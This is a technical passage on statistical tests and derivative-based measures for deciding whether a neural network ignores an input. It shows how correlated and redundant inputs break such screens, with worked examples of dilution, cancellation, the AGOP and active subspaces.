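
1. Train a network and compute ν_j.
2. Shuffle column j, which breaks its link with the label, and train a new network on the altered data.
3. Compute ν_j for the new network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these scores that exceed the original one.

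The new networks have the same architecture and training procedure as the original, so their scores also reflect any overfitting and leftover starting weights. In simulations with 500 examples and four independent inputs, the false-positive rate was between 2.4% and 5.6% for networks with one or two hidden layers. The test also gave sensible results on real data from 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Two genes with known links to the disease were significant (p of 0.01 or less), but a third such gene was not (p = 0.086). Two genes included for comparison because of their links to other conditions had p-values of 0.41 and 0.76.

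The computation is heavy. The simulations used 500 shuffles per input, which for a credit model with 23 inputs would mean training 11,500 networks.

Shuffling also breaks the link between x_j and the other inputs, so the shuffled column can have a lower floor than the original. With eight inputs, the false-positive rate was 5% when they were independent, 9% when their average correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. The paper recommends the test only when the inputs are close to independent.

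### A Bayesian version

Liu and colleagues train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Drawing many sets of weights gives many values for the derivative at a given row. They measure the evidence that the true derivative is zero as the share of these values whose probability density is no higher than the density at zero. This share is close to 1 if the values are centred on zero and close to 0 if zero lies far out in a tail.

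This test uses the signed derivative for each row and then takes a quantile over the rows, because ν_j can't be negative and so its distribution can't be centred on zero. If the test used ν_j, a small noise floor would count as strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues reused Horel and Giesecke's formula with much noisier labels (a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.0001). The evidence for a zero derivative was 0.64 for the irrelevant input, 0.28 for x_7, and 0.03 or less for the other six inputs. In a larger test with 100 inputs, 50 of them irrelevant, the method classified every input correctly with 10,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, it missed 16% of the relevant inputs, and 18% of the inputs it classified as significant were irrelevant.

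The Bayesian test and ν_j give different results for dead inputs. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the data carry no information about a dead pixel's weights, so an exact Bayesian method leaves those weights with the distribution they had before training. Almost every network drawn from this distribution depends on the pixel and has a positive ν_j. But the derivatives are centred on zero, so the pixel would be insignificant under the Bayesian test.

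### Testing the data or describing the network

All these tests use a network to find out whether the label depends on x_j, which is a question about f_0. A particular network can differ from f_0 in which inputs it depends on. In the linear case with 200 examples, the network depends on each irrelevant input with a typical slope of 0.1, yet a good test at the 5% level would call such an input insignificant 95% of the time. A lender who reported that result as proof that the network ignores the input would be wrong.

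We don't need a significance test for a finished network, because we can compute its derivatives wherever we like and apply the earlier results directly. A badly trained or heavily penalised network can also ignore a relevant input.

Other significance tests measure changes in prediction error instead of derivatives. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) notes that most test statistics for this purpose are differences in scores such as the mean squared error. One example is *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025), which tests a single model without retraining it. It replaces x_j with a typical value in each row of a separate test set, records how much the loss rises, and tests whether the median rise is above zero. This gives exact p-values for any kind of model.

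But the test only shows whether x_j helps the model predict. Suppose the label is x_1 plus noise and the network computes x_1 + 0.3·x_2, where x_2 is an independent standard normal input. Replacing x_2 with its mean of 0 improves the predictions on average, so AICO would usually find x_2 insignificant, even though the network uses it and ν_2 is 0.09.

### Noise probes

The random inputs that Horel and Giesecke add can also serve as a simple threshold on their own. We add several columns of random numbers to the data, train the network once, and compute ν_j for all the columns. If an input's ν_j is no higher than those of the random columns, then by this measure it has no more influence than columns we know to be irrelevant.

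A probe should have the same distribution as the input we compare it with, because ν_j depends on the input's units and the floor may depend on the shape of the distribution. A shuffled copy of the input's column has the same distribution. If an irrelevant input is independent of the others, it and its k probes are interchangeable, so it scores above all of them with probability 1/(k + 1). We therefore need 19 probes for a false-positive rate of 5%.

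Testing many inputs takes more probes. If M irrelevant inputs and k probes are all interchangeable, one of the M inputs has the highest score with probability M/(M + k). Keeping this probability at 5% for 20 irrelevant inputs takes 380 probes.

Adding so many columns can change the result. In the linear example with 200 examples and 100 inputs, 19 probes raise the floor from about 0.010 to 0.0125, and 100 probes would leave too few examples to determine the weights. For small datasets, it is better to add a few probes at a time and train several networks.

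We have to add probes before training, so we can't use them on a network already trained without them. They are also unreliable for inputs whose scores have a different floor. Training can reduce a probe's weights because the probe varies, but a dead input's weights stay where they started, so a dead input can score higher than every probe. An irrelevant input that correlates with others can also score higher than every probe.

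### Training with exact zeros

We can change the training to make a network ignore its irrelevant inputs completely. Ordinary weight decay isn't enough, because it gets weaker as a weight gets smaller. The weights of an irrelevant input therefore settle at small nonzero values, where weight decay balances the effect of the input's chance correlation with the noise.

A group penalty adds

λ·Σ_j ‖W_j‖

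to the loss, where W_j contains all the first-layer weights for input j and ‖W_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The pull of this penalty has strength λ however small the weights are. If the data pull less strongly than that, the weights go all the way to zero. The optimiser needs an extra step that sets very small groups to zero, since plain gradient descent would jump back and forth around it.

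If x_j enters the network only through the first layer and all the weights in W_j are zero, the output can't depend on x_j. This proof needs no assumptions about gaps, correlations or the distribution of the inputs, and anyone with access to the weights can check it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature selection with annealing for shallow neural networks* that penalties of this type depend too heavily on the choice of λ. They instead fix the number of inputs to keep. Their first method trains for one pass through the data, keeps the k inputs with the largest ‖W_j‖, sets the weights of the others to zero, and repeats. An input can return if its weights grow again in the next pass. Their second method, annealing, removes inputs permanently but gradually, so that the weights of a relevant input have time to grow.

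Neither method is always better. Li and colleagues tested both on data with 10,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, six of which were relevant. When the label was a number, the first method chose the right six inputs in all 100 datasets, while 10% of the annealing method's choices were wrong. When the label was yes or no, 65% of the first method's choices were wrong, compared with 7% of the annealing method's.

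A zero therefore proves that the network ignores an input, but the input may still be relevant. The network is more likely to ignore a relevant input when inputs interact. In the hardest test, the label depended only on whether the product of a few inputs was positive, so no single input carried any information about the label by itself. The test had 20 inputs and 3,000 examples, and Li and colleagues gave the methods the number of relevant inputs.

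| Relevant inputs | Wrong choices, annealing | Wrong choices, first method | Wrong choices, picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 87% | 85% |
| 4 | 29% | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 64% | 79% | 75% |

The first method did no better than chance, and annealing did only slightly better when five inputs were relevant. Most of the networks' zeros in that case were correct, but only because 15 of the 20 inputs were irrelevant.

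## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated or redundant?

Most of the results so far assumed independent inputs, but the columns of a real dataset are usually partly redundant. A lender may record a customer's balance in each of the last six months, and each balance is likely to be close to the one before. Image pixels are even more redundant. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance of MNIST's 784 pixels. When inputs can substitute for one another, many different networks make the same predictions on the data, but their average squared derivatives can be very different.

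### A linear function of two correlated inputs

Take f = a·x_1 + b·x_2, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The slopes are a and b everywhere, so ν_1 = a² and ν_2 = b² whatever ρ is. The output variance does depend on ρ:

D = a² + b² + 2abρ.

To find the conditional effect of x_1, we can write x_1 = ρ·x_2 + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is standard normal and independent of x_2. Once we know x_2, only z varies, so the remaining variance of the output is a²(1 − ρ²). *Comparison of Active Subspaces and Global Sensitivity Measures*, by Kucherenko, Yatsyshin and Shah, gives the corresponding formula for a sum of two inputs with any variances.

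The table shows what happens to f = x_1 + x_2 as the correlation changes. By symmetry, the values for x_2 are the same.

| ρ | ν_1 | Output variance D | ν_1/D | Share of D that x_1 explains alone | Conditional effect of x_1 as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
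| 0.99 | 1 | 3.98 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The last three columns agree only when the inputs are independent. At ρ = 0.9, x_1 explains 95% of the output by itself but adds only 5% once we know x_2. *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) shows that this 5% is still the smallest possible error for an approximation that doesn't use x_1.

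The Sobol' split also stops working. Hart and Gremaud apply its formulas to the same function and get (1 + ρ)/2 for each input and −ρ for their interaction. A negative share of the variance makes no sense, and f has no interaction between its inputs. The proof of the bound on the total index requires the variances of the split's terms to add up to D, but they no longer do because the terms are correlated with one another.

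The plain ν_j does not reflect the correlation because it measures the slope with all other inputs fixed. Kucherenko and colleagues let x_2 move with x_1 as the correlation predicts, which gives (1 + ρ)² instead of 1. *Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables* (Lamboni and Kucherenko, 2026) also adapts derivative-based methods to dependent inputs.

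### Dilution

Suppose that a dataset has ten identical copies of a standard normal input x, and that the network gives each of them a weight of 0.1:

f = 0.1·x_1 + 0.1·x_2 + … + 0.1·x_10 = x.

Each copy has ν_j = 0.01. The output variance and the Poincaré constant are both 1, so the bound for each copy is 1%, well below the 5% cutoff. Screening the inputs one at a time would drop all ten copies, leaving nothing of the output. If the dataset had only one column for x, its weight and score would both be 1, making the score a hundred times that of each copy.

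Adding up the bounds, as we did for groups of independent inputs, gives 10%, which is enough to catch this case. But it fails with more copies. If m copies have a weight of 1/m each, their scores add up to 1/m, which is below 5% when m is more than 20.

The same problem arises when inputs are only moderately correlated. If 100 inputs each have a weight of 0.01 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the scores add up to 0.01 and the output variance is 0.505. The summed bound is then 2%, although these inputs make up the whole function. In general, if m inputs have equal weights and every pair has correlation r, their combined variance is 1 + (m − 1)·r times the sum of their scores. Neighbouring pixels in an image could easily be this correlated.

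There is a warning sign in these examples. Valid bounds for independent inputs must add up to at least 1, and here they add up to far less, so we know that some assumption has failed. But a loose bound for another input can hide the problem. Add an independent standard normal input y to the ten copies:

f = 3·max(0, y) + 0.1·x_1 + … + 0.1·x_10.

The bound for y is 1.11, so the sum of the bounds passes the check. The ten copies together account for 25% of the output variance, but their bounds add up to 2.5%, so even the stricter screen for groups would drop them.

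### Cancellation

Correlated inputs can also have scores that are far too high for the effect they have on real data. Let

f = 11·x_1 − 10·x_2,

with a correlation of 0.9999. The two inputs might be readings from two thermometers in the same room. The scores are 121 and 100, but the output variance is only 1.022, because the two large terms almost cancel. We can also write the function as x_1 + 10·(x_1 − x_2). The difference between the readings has a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the output is nearly equal to x_1. The conditional effect of x_2 is 100·(1 − 0.9999²), or 0.02, which is about 2% of the output variance.

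Ranking the inputs by ν_j would therefore be badly wrong. If we add an independent input x_3 with a weight of 2, it accounts for 80% of the new output's variance, but its score is only 4, far below the scores of the other two inputs.

The high score for x_2 still correctly indicates that the output depends on x_2. If the second thermometer breaks and reads one unit too high, the output falls by 10, about ten times its usual standard deviation. Trained networks can have similar weaknesses. Melamed and colleagues prove that in their two-layer ReLU networks, with enough redundant directions, a small change that breaks the redundancy is very likely to flip the predicted class. The same direction works for every input, although the sign and size of the change can differ.

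Cancellation also makes it risky to fix an input at its mean. Setting x_2 to its mean of 0 turns the output into 11·x_1, and the mean squared error is 98 times the output variance. Replacing x_2 with its best prediction from x_1, which is 0.9999·x_1, reduces the error to 2% of the output variance. Hart and Gremaud advise against the plain mean for dependent inputs and recommend predicting the input from the others instead.

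### A higher noise floor

Ordinary training on noisy data can produce large weights of opposite sign. One example is least squares with an irrelevant input x_j of variance 1. If a linear regression of x_j on the other inputs explains a share R² of its variance, the residual e_j has variance 1 − R².

The least-squares weight of x_j depends only on e_j, because the other inputs can already reproduce the rest of x_j. Since x_j is irrelevant, this weight comes entirely from chance correlation between e_j and the label noise. Its variance is the noise variance σ² divided by the sum of e_j² over the n examples, so the expected score is about

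E[ν_j] = σ² / (n·(1 − R²)).

With 1,000 examples and σ = 1, this gives the following values.

| R² | Expected ν_j | Expected conditional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 0.001 |

The last column is the score multiplied by 1 − R². It stays constant because a large weight on x_j comes with compensating weights on the inputs that predict it. A high R² therefore makes the score much higher without making predictions on new data of the same kind any worse. An irrelevant input with an R² of 0.99 would typically outscore an independent, relevant input with a true weight of 0.1, whose score is about 0.01.

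The weights of 11 and −10 could arise this way. Suppose the label is x_1 plus noise with σ = 1, and x_2 has a correlation of 0.9999 with x_1. With 50 examples, the expected score of x_2 is about 100, so a weight of 10 or −10 would be typical.

A table of pairwise correlations may not reveal redundancy. Regressing each input on all the others is a better check. Suppose a dataset contains ten independent columns with equal variances and an eleventh column with their total. The total has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of the other columns, but regressing it on all ten gives an R² of 1.

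This can also happen without label noise. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) fits linear models to noise-free labels that follow a curve. The part of the curve that a straight line can't fit acts like noise. If the data have a small spread s in a direction that doesn't affect the label, the fitted weight in that direction is of the order of 1/(s·√n). For two near-copies, that direction is the difference x_1 − x_2. In the paper's experiments, ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones to keep the slope in such a direction small.

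Noise probes don't correct for this, because a shuffled column has no correlation with the other inputs. If an irrelevant input has an R² of 0.9 with the other inputs, its weight in a least-squares fit typically varies about three times as much as the weight of its shuffled copy. The irrelevant input would then score above the 95th percentile of such probes about 54% of the time, instead of 5%. This problem didn't arise in Horel and Giesecke's experiment with correlated inputs, because their irrelevant input had an R² of 0.

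### How training chooses among equivalent weightings

If x_1 and x_2 are exact copies, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions as 1 and 0, or 11 and −10. The trained network's scores therefore depend on which of these weightings training produces.

Under gradient descent, both weights always receive the same update, because the two inputs are equal in every example and each weight's gradient depends on its own input only through the factor x_j. Training changes the sum of the weights until it fits the data, but their difference keeps its initial value. The same is true of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, because it scales each weight's update by that weight's gradient history, and the two histories are identical.

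The table shows the result for a label equal to x_1.

| Starting weights | Final weights | ν_1 | ν_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and −0.5 | 1.05 and −0.05 | 1.10 | 0.0025 |
| −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

All three models make identical predictions on the data. A screen with a 5% cutoff would keep both inputs in the first model, drop x_2 in the second and drop x_1 in the third. Someone who trained only one model could not tell that the result depended on the random starting weights.

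A network with a hidden layer works the same way. For each hidden unit, the difference between its weights for x_1 and x_2 stays at its starting value. We can estimate how much the two derivatives differ as a result by using a formula that Melamed and colleagues derive for directions in which the data never vary. In their two-layer network with d inputs, if half of the units are active, the expected squared difference between the derivatives is 1/d. The derivatives therefore typically differ by about 0.2 with 23 inputs and by less than 0.04 with 784. The split between copies is more even in networks with many inputs, at least if the starting weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows, as they do in this setup.

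**Near-copies.** When the copies are not exact, the data determine both weights, but gradient descent may take a very long time to find them. This time, as He and colleagues show, is proportional to 1/s², where s is again the spread of the data in the narrow direction. In a linear model with a squared-error loss, a correlation of 0.9999 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error in the sum of the weights halves about every 3 steps, while the error in their difference takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

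A training run of a few thousand steps therefore barely changes the difference from its initial value. This keeps the weights from reaching the inflated noise floor in the table above, which assumes an exact least-squares fit, but the scores reflect the starting weights more than the data.

**Weight decay** penalizes the squares of the weights, which makes an equal split the unique optimum, because w_1² + w_2² is smallest for a fixed sum when the two weights are equal. The data still largely determine the sum, but the difference between the weights shrinks at the same rate as the weights of a dead input. With the same learning rate and penalty as in that example (0.1 and 0.0005), 61% of the difference remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000.

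Weight decay also reduces cancellation between near-copies. If an exact least-squares fit gives weights of 11 and −10 at a correlation of 0.9999, this penalty shrinks them to about 2.25 and −1.25. A stronger penalty would bring them closer together but distort the rest of the fit. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports this trade-off in networks without activation functions, where stronger weight decay removes errors outside the data's subspace faster but increases the regression error.

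Weight decay dilutes the scores of duplicated inputs by spreading the weight evenly across the copies. With m copies, each gets 1/m of the total weight and therefore about 1/m² of the score that a single column would have. This even split makes the scores more reproducible from one training run to the next, but it also makes a screen more likely to drop every copy of an important input.

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. It discourages weights that cancel, since weights of 11 and −10 have a penalty of 21, while weights of 1 and 0 have a penalty of 1. But it doesn't determine the split, because any two nonnegative weights that add up to 1 have the same penalty, so ν_1 can be anything from 0 to 1. While both weights are positive, the penalty's gradient is also the same for each, so gradient descent still leaves their difference unchanged.

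The group penalty that can set all of an input's first-layer weights to zero has the same problem. If x_2 is an exact copy of x_1, the penalty on the two inputs is ‖W_1‖ + ‖W_2‖, which is the same for every split of a given total weight in which W_1 and W_2 point in the same direction. Zero weights on x_1 still prove that the output doesn't depend on that column. But if x_1 is a feature the law forbids lenders to use and x_2 gets all the weight, the output depends on the forbidden feature as much as if the network had used x_1 directly.

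### What is left of the guarantee

Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, notes that the usual derivative-based bounds on total indices fail when inputs are not independent. We can still get a weaker guarantee by bounding the conditional effect directly instead of using the Sobol' decomposition.

1. Fix all the inputs except x_j. The output is now a function of x_j alone, and x_j follows its conditional distribution given the other inputs.
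2. Apply the one-variable Poincaré inequality to that distribution. The variance of the output is at most C_j(x_−j) times the mean squared slope, where C_j(x_−j) is the Poincaré constant of the conditional distribution.
3. Average over the other inputs.

The result is

E[Var(f | X_−j)] ≤ E[C_j(X_−j)·(∂f/∂x_j)²].

If C_j(x_−j) never exceeds a constant C, the right-hand side is at most C·ν_j. Dividing by D bounds the conditional effect as a share of the output variance.

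Others have used the same argument to reduce the number of variables in a model. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) applies the Poincaré inequality to the distribution of the inputs conditional on a few summary features, then averages over those features. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018) proves a version for normal inputs, including correlated ones, and uses it to bound the error from dropping directions in input space.

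For jointly normal inputs, the constant is simple. Given the other inputs, x_j is normal with variance σ_j²·(1 − R²), where σ_j² is its overall variance, and this is the same whatever values the other inputs have. So

E[Var(f | X_−j)] ≤ σ_j²·(1 − R²)·ν_j.

For the linear function at the start of this section, the bound for x_1 is exact and equals a²(1 − ρ²). For f = 11·x_1 − 10·x_2, the factor 1 − R² is 0.0002, and multiplying the score of 100 for x_2 by this factor gives the correct effect of 0.02. The conditional bound therefore corrects the false alarms that come from cancellation and from an inflated noise floor.

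The bound can also be much tighter for other distributions. Suppose x_1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x_2 equals x_1 plus an independent error uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. If we know x_2, then x_1 is uniform on an interval at most 0.1 wide, so its constant is at most 0.001, compared with 0.101 if we don't know x_2.

### When the ordinary constant is too small

For jointly normal inputs, we can also use the ordinary constant σ_j². It is never smaller than σ_j²·(1 − R²), so it gives a valid but looser bound on the conditional effect. For other distributions, the ordinary constant can be too small.

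For example, let x_1 be uniform between 0 and 3, and let b be 1 when x_1 is between 1 and 2 and 0 otherwise. Take

f = (1 − b)·s(x_1),

where s is 0 up to x_1 = 1, rises smoothly to 1 at x_1 = 2, and stays there. The slope with respect to x_1 is zero at every possible data point: when x_1 is in the middle third, the factor 1 − b is 0, and elsewhere s is flat. So ν_1 = 0. But when b = 0, x_1 is equally likely to be in the lower or the upper third, and the output is 0 or 1 accordingly. The conditional effect of x_1 is 1/6, which is 75% of the output variance.

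The distribution of x_1 has no gap, and its ordinary constant is 0.91. The gap appears only once we know b, so a histogram of x_1 wouldn't show it. To be sure of the bound, we would need the distribution of x_1 for every combination of the other inputs, and with many inputs we rarely have enough data to estimate this. The normal formula needs only a regression, but its guarantee holds only if the inputs are jointly normal.

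### Why we can't drop several inputs together

A correct bound on one input's conditional effect doesn't limit the effect of dropping two inputs at once. If x_j is an exact copy of another input, its conditional variance given the other inputs is zero, so its conditional effect is also zero, however large its weight or ν_j. In the example with ten copies, each copy has a conditional effect of 0. Each bound is correct, because we could delete any one copy and recover its value from the others. But the bounds also add up to 0, even though deleting all ten copies removes the entire output.

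The same thing happens without exact copies. Hart and Gremaud give the example

f = 20·x_1 + 16·x_2 + 12·x_3 + 10·x_4 + 4·x_5,

with normal inputs of variance 1. The correlation of x_1 is 0.5 with x_2, 0.5 with x_3 and 0.8 with x_5, and x_3 and x_5 have a correlation of 0.3. The other pairs are uncorrelated. As shares of the output variance, the results for the two inputs with the largest weights are as follows.

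| | x_1 | x_2 | Sum of the two | True joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν_j/D | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.402 | 0.423 |
| Conditional effect | 0.0087 | 0.0196 | 0.0283 | 0.423 |

Because f is linear and the inputs are normal, the conditional bounds are exact. Their sum is below 5% of the output variance, but dropping the two inputs together loses 42%. Even the sum of the ordinary bounds is slightly less than the joint effect.

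To bound the effect of a group, we need a Poincaré inequality for the whole group. Heredia gives one for correlated normal inputs in which the right-hand side is the average of

Σ_j Σ_k Σ_jk·(∂f/∂x_j)·(∂f/∂x_k),

where Σ_jk is the covariance of x_j and x_k. For the ten copies, this equals 1, the correct variance. The products of different derivatives, which are the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP when we average them, account for 0.9 of it. The ten values of ν_j account for only 0.1.

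We can still drop inputs one at a time if we recompute the effects after each step. In Hart and Gremaud's example, replacing f with its best approximation without x_1 loses 0.9% of the output variance. In the new function, x_2 also accounts for part of the influence of x_1, and its conditional effect rises from 2% to 41% of the original variance. The two losses add up exactly to the joint effect, because the error from the first step is uncorrelated with every function of the remaining inputs. With the ten copies, the entire loss comes at the tenth deletion.

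## Can derivative-based measures be repaired for correlated inputs?

The average squared derivatives omit the products of different derivatives, which matter when inputs are correlated. Several proposed repairs include these products, and some of them make it safe to screen a whole group of inputs. Others give non-zero scores to inputs that the network never reads, which is useful for some questions but not for deciding what the network ignores.

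### The average gradient outer product

Write ∇f for the gradient, the column of all d partial derivatives at a point. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the d × d matrix

A = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

whose entry in row j and column k is E[(∂f/∂x_j)·(∂f/∂x_k)], so its diagonal is the list ν_1, …, ν_d. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the slopes for two inputs tend to have the same sign at the same points, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs.

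These entries let us compute the mean squared slope in any direction. If we move the inputs along a vector z, the output changes at the rate zᵀ∇f. The mean square of this rate is zᵀAz, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. When z is the unit vector along axis j, zᵀAz equals ν_j.

For the two thermometers, with f = 11·x_1 − 10·x_2, the matrix is as follows.

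| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 121 | −110 |
| x_2 | −110 | 100 |

Moving both inputs up together changes the output at rate 1, and the formula gives 121 + 100 − 220 = 1. When the inputs move in opposite directions, the rate is 21 and the formula gives 121 + 100 + 220 = 441, which is 21². The function 11·x_1 + 10·x_2 has the same diagonal, but its rate is 21 when the inputs move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. So we can't tell from ν_1 and ν_2 alone whether the effects of two correlated inputs cancel or add up.

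The off-diagonal entries don't help find an input that ν_j misses. If ν_j is zero, the slope for x_j is zero at practically every point, and so is its product with any other slope.

Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, combine the entries into one score per input:

φ_j = ν_j + ½·Σ|A_jk|, summed over all k other than j.

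The φ score is derived from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a team. If m copies of an input have a weight of 1/m each, their φ scores add up to (m + 1)/(2m), which is always more than a half, while their ν scores add up to only 1/m. But each copy's φ score still shrinks, from 0.055 with ten copies to 0.005 with a hundred, so a screen that looks at one input at a time would still drop them all. φ also uses absolute values, which discard the signs, so 11·x_1 − 10·x_2 and 11·x_1 + 10·x_2 get the same scores, 176 for x_1 and 155 for x_2.

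### Active subspaces

The eigenvectors of A are d perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. The leading eigenvector is the direction with the largest mean squared slope. If k eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, f depends almost entirely on k combinations of the inputs. The space spanned by those k eigenvectors is called the active subspace. For the two thermometers, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 221. Its eigenvector is (0.74, −0.67), and the output depends only on that combination of the two readings.

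In *Comparison of Active Subspaces and Global Sensitivity Measures for Problems with Rotations*, Kucherenko, Yatsyshin and Shah (2022) rotated the first two inputs of the Ishigami function by 45 degrees, so that each new input is a mixture of both old ones. Before the rotation, ν is about 7.7 and 24.5 for these inputs. Afterwards it is about 16.1 for both, the average of the old values, and the estimated total indices are 0.75 and 0.73. These single-input scores no longer show that the function depends very differently on two directions, but the eigenvalues don't change and the eigenvectors recover the original axes.

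This is useful for simplifying a function, but we cannot use it to decide which columns to delete. Each recovered direction contains both new inputs, so we need both columns to compute either direction. Some functions cannot be simplified this way. For the product of d independent standard normal inputs, A is the identity matrix, as Lamboni and Kucherenko point out, so every direction is equally active.

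We can return to single inputs with activity scores, which Duan and Ökten also discuss. The score of input j is the sum of λ_i·w_ij² over the leading m eigenvectors, where λ_i is the eigenvalue and w_ij is the eigenvector's entry for input j. The score equals ν_j when all d eigenvectors are included and cannot exceed ν_j with fewer. A valid bound on the total index therefore has to add the next eigenvalue, which makes it at least as loose as the bound from ν_j. For inputs uniform between −1 and 1, Duan and Ökten give this bound with a constant of 1/(4π²), but the correct constant is 4/π². With their constant, the bound for f = x_1 would put the total index of x_1 at no more than 0.08, when the true index is 1.

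Correlated inputs pose a more basic problem, because A describes the slopes but not how the inputs vary together. The thermometer data hardly vary along A's leading eigenvector. Their variance is only 0.0046 in that direction, compared with about 2 in the direction in which both readings rise.

### Can we read the AGOP off the weights?

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes the weights of each layer match the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. For the first layer, this Neural Feature Ansatz says that

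W_1ᵀW_1 is proportional to A,

where W_1 is the matrix of first-layer weights. Later versions allow a power of A. The diagonal of W_1ᵀW_1 holds ‖W_j‖², the sum of the squared first-layer weights for each input. If the ansatz held exactly, we could compare the ν_j of different inputs without any data, just by looking at the weights.

The two matrices often match closely in experiments. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between their entries was between 0.970 and 0.998. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and the median correlation was above 0.85. In those experiments, they started the first-layer weights near zero to reduce the influence of the starting values.

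High correlations like these are weaker evidence that a measure works for screening than they seem, because the largest entries dominate a correlation and screening depends on the smallest ones. Two matrices can correlate at 0.99 even if an input's entry is ten times too large in one of them, as long as that entry is tiny compared with the rest in both matrices.

The proofs cover special cases. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the ansatz for certain ways of training one layer at a time. Tansley and colleagues prove a version for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. In their version, A is raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers. A chain of L single weights, all equal to w, shows where the power comes from. The chain computes w^L·x, so its squared slope is w^(2L). The Lth root of this is w², the square of the first weight.

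This proof assumes that neighbouring layers start with weights of matching size. If they don't, weight decay makes the sizes match over time. In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between W_1ᵀW_1 and the fifth root of A rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards.

With ReLUs the match can fail even if the network computes the label perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example

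f = max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2),

with data spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. A network with one hidden unit per term has W_1ᵀW_1 equal to the identity matrix. But both units are active in a quarter of cases, so A has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ off it, and no power of this matrix is proportional to the identity.

Screening single inputs uses only the diagonals, which agree in that example but don't have to. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function stays the same but the unit's contribution to W_1ᵀW_1 grows a hundredfold. Weight decay discourages such imbalances, but it doesn't make the diagonals proportional. For example, we can compute the earlier function 2·max(0, x_1) + 0.1·x_2 with one unit for x_1 and two for x_2, each with incoming and outgoing weights of equal size. The squared incoming weights then sum to 2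 for x_1 and 0.2 for x_2, a ratio of 10, while ν_1 is 200 times ν_2. On the earlier four-input dataset of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, W_1ᵀW_1 and A had almost nothing in common.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) uses the leading eigenvectors of A to track which directions a network has learned as it trains. The networks learned to imitate a teacher network whose output depends on only a few directions. In all 33 setups, the training loss went up and down for thousands of steps while the leading eigenvectors matched the teacher's directions or kept moving closer to them. In some runs, the average loss was flat or rising as the match improved. Kumar used an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, and common approximations to it disrupted the effect in deep networks. Still, a flat loss doesn't show that A has settled, so it is safer to compute the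 scores from the final weights.

Computing A directly takes one backward pass per data point, so there is little reason to rely on the ansatz for a screen.

### Screening a group along the directions in which it varies

Redundant inputs move together, so we can screen them as a group. We take a direction z of length 1 that describes their shared movement and multiply the mean squared slope along it, zᵀAz, by the variance of the data along it. For the ten copies, the squared slope is 0.1 and the variance is 10, so the product is 1, which is the whole output variance. For the earlier example of 100 inputs with weights of 0.01 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, the product is 0.01 × 50.5 = 0.505, again the whole output variance, whereas the inputs' separate bounds added up to 2% of it.

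However, a single shared direction can miss an effect. The function x_1 − x_2 has zero slope when both inputs rise together, but its variance is still 0.2 at a correlation of 0.9. To avoid missing such effects, we need every direction in which the group varies. The principal components of the data are a suitable set because they are perpendicular to one another and the data are uncorrelated along them. For the two thermometers, they give the following.

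| Direction | Variance of the data | Mean squared slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings rise together | 1.9999 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| One rises and the other falls | 0.0001 | 220.5 | 0.022 |

The products add up to 1.022, the correct output variance. The large slope contributes little because the readings almost never move that way.

This sum equals E[∇fᵀΣ∇f], where Σ is the covariance matrix, and it is the right-hand side of Heredia's inequality for correlated normal inputs. To screen a group, we use only the slopes and covariances of its own members and divide by D. The result is an upper bound on the group's total index if the group is jointly normal and independent of all the other inputs. The bound is exact if f is linear in the group's inputs.

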